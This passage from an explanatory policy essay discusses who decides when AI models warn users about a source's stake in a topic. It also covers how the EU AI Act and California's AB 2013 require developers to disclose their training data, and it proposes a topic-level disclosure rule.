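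In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding when to warn users about a source's stake in a subject is a smaller decision, but OpenAI has a conflict of interest there because it sells advertising in ChatGPT and would be deciding whether to warn users about its advertisers' pages.

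Governments can misuse such labels too. Russia requires organisations it designates as "foreign agents" to print that label on what they publish, and it has designated independent news outlets. Some of these outlets do receive money from abroad, so a label can be accurate about funding and still serve mainly to discredit its target.

Developers could limit this power by publishing their lists, applying the same test to critics as to companies, and letting sources appeal. They could also let users switch the correction off. OpenAI's 2025 rule on objectivity already lets users ask for an answer from a particular point of view.

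### Rules on disclosing training data

Outsiders could check a developer's choices more easily if they knew what the model had trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and synthetic data, in more general terms. If they collected text from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

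An outsider could look up who owns the listed domains. The list might cover most of the text, as the largest sites did in Gao and colleagues' corpus, but it would miss many small company sites. It also doesn't break down the text by topic or show which pages survived filtering. A researcher could collect the listed sites' pages on purifiers from a public web archive and sort them by owner. That would give a rough estimate of the text available to the developer, which may differ a lot from the text it used.

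California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires less detail on this point. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They don't have to list web domains, so an outsider would learn little about who wrote the training text about any one product.

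Neither law would let an outsider calculate what share of a model's training text on purifiers comes from interested parties. A rule for this purpose could ask developers to search their final training data for a few hundred topics that a regulator chooses and to publish, for each topic, the share of text from each type of site owner. Developers wouldn't have to release any documents, but someone would still have to decide which owners count as interested.
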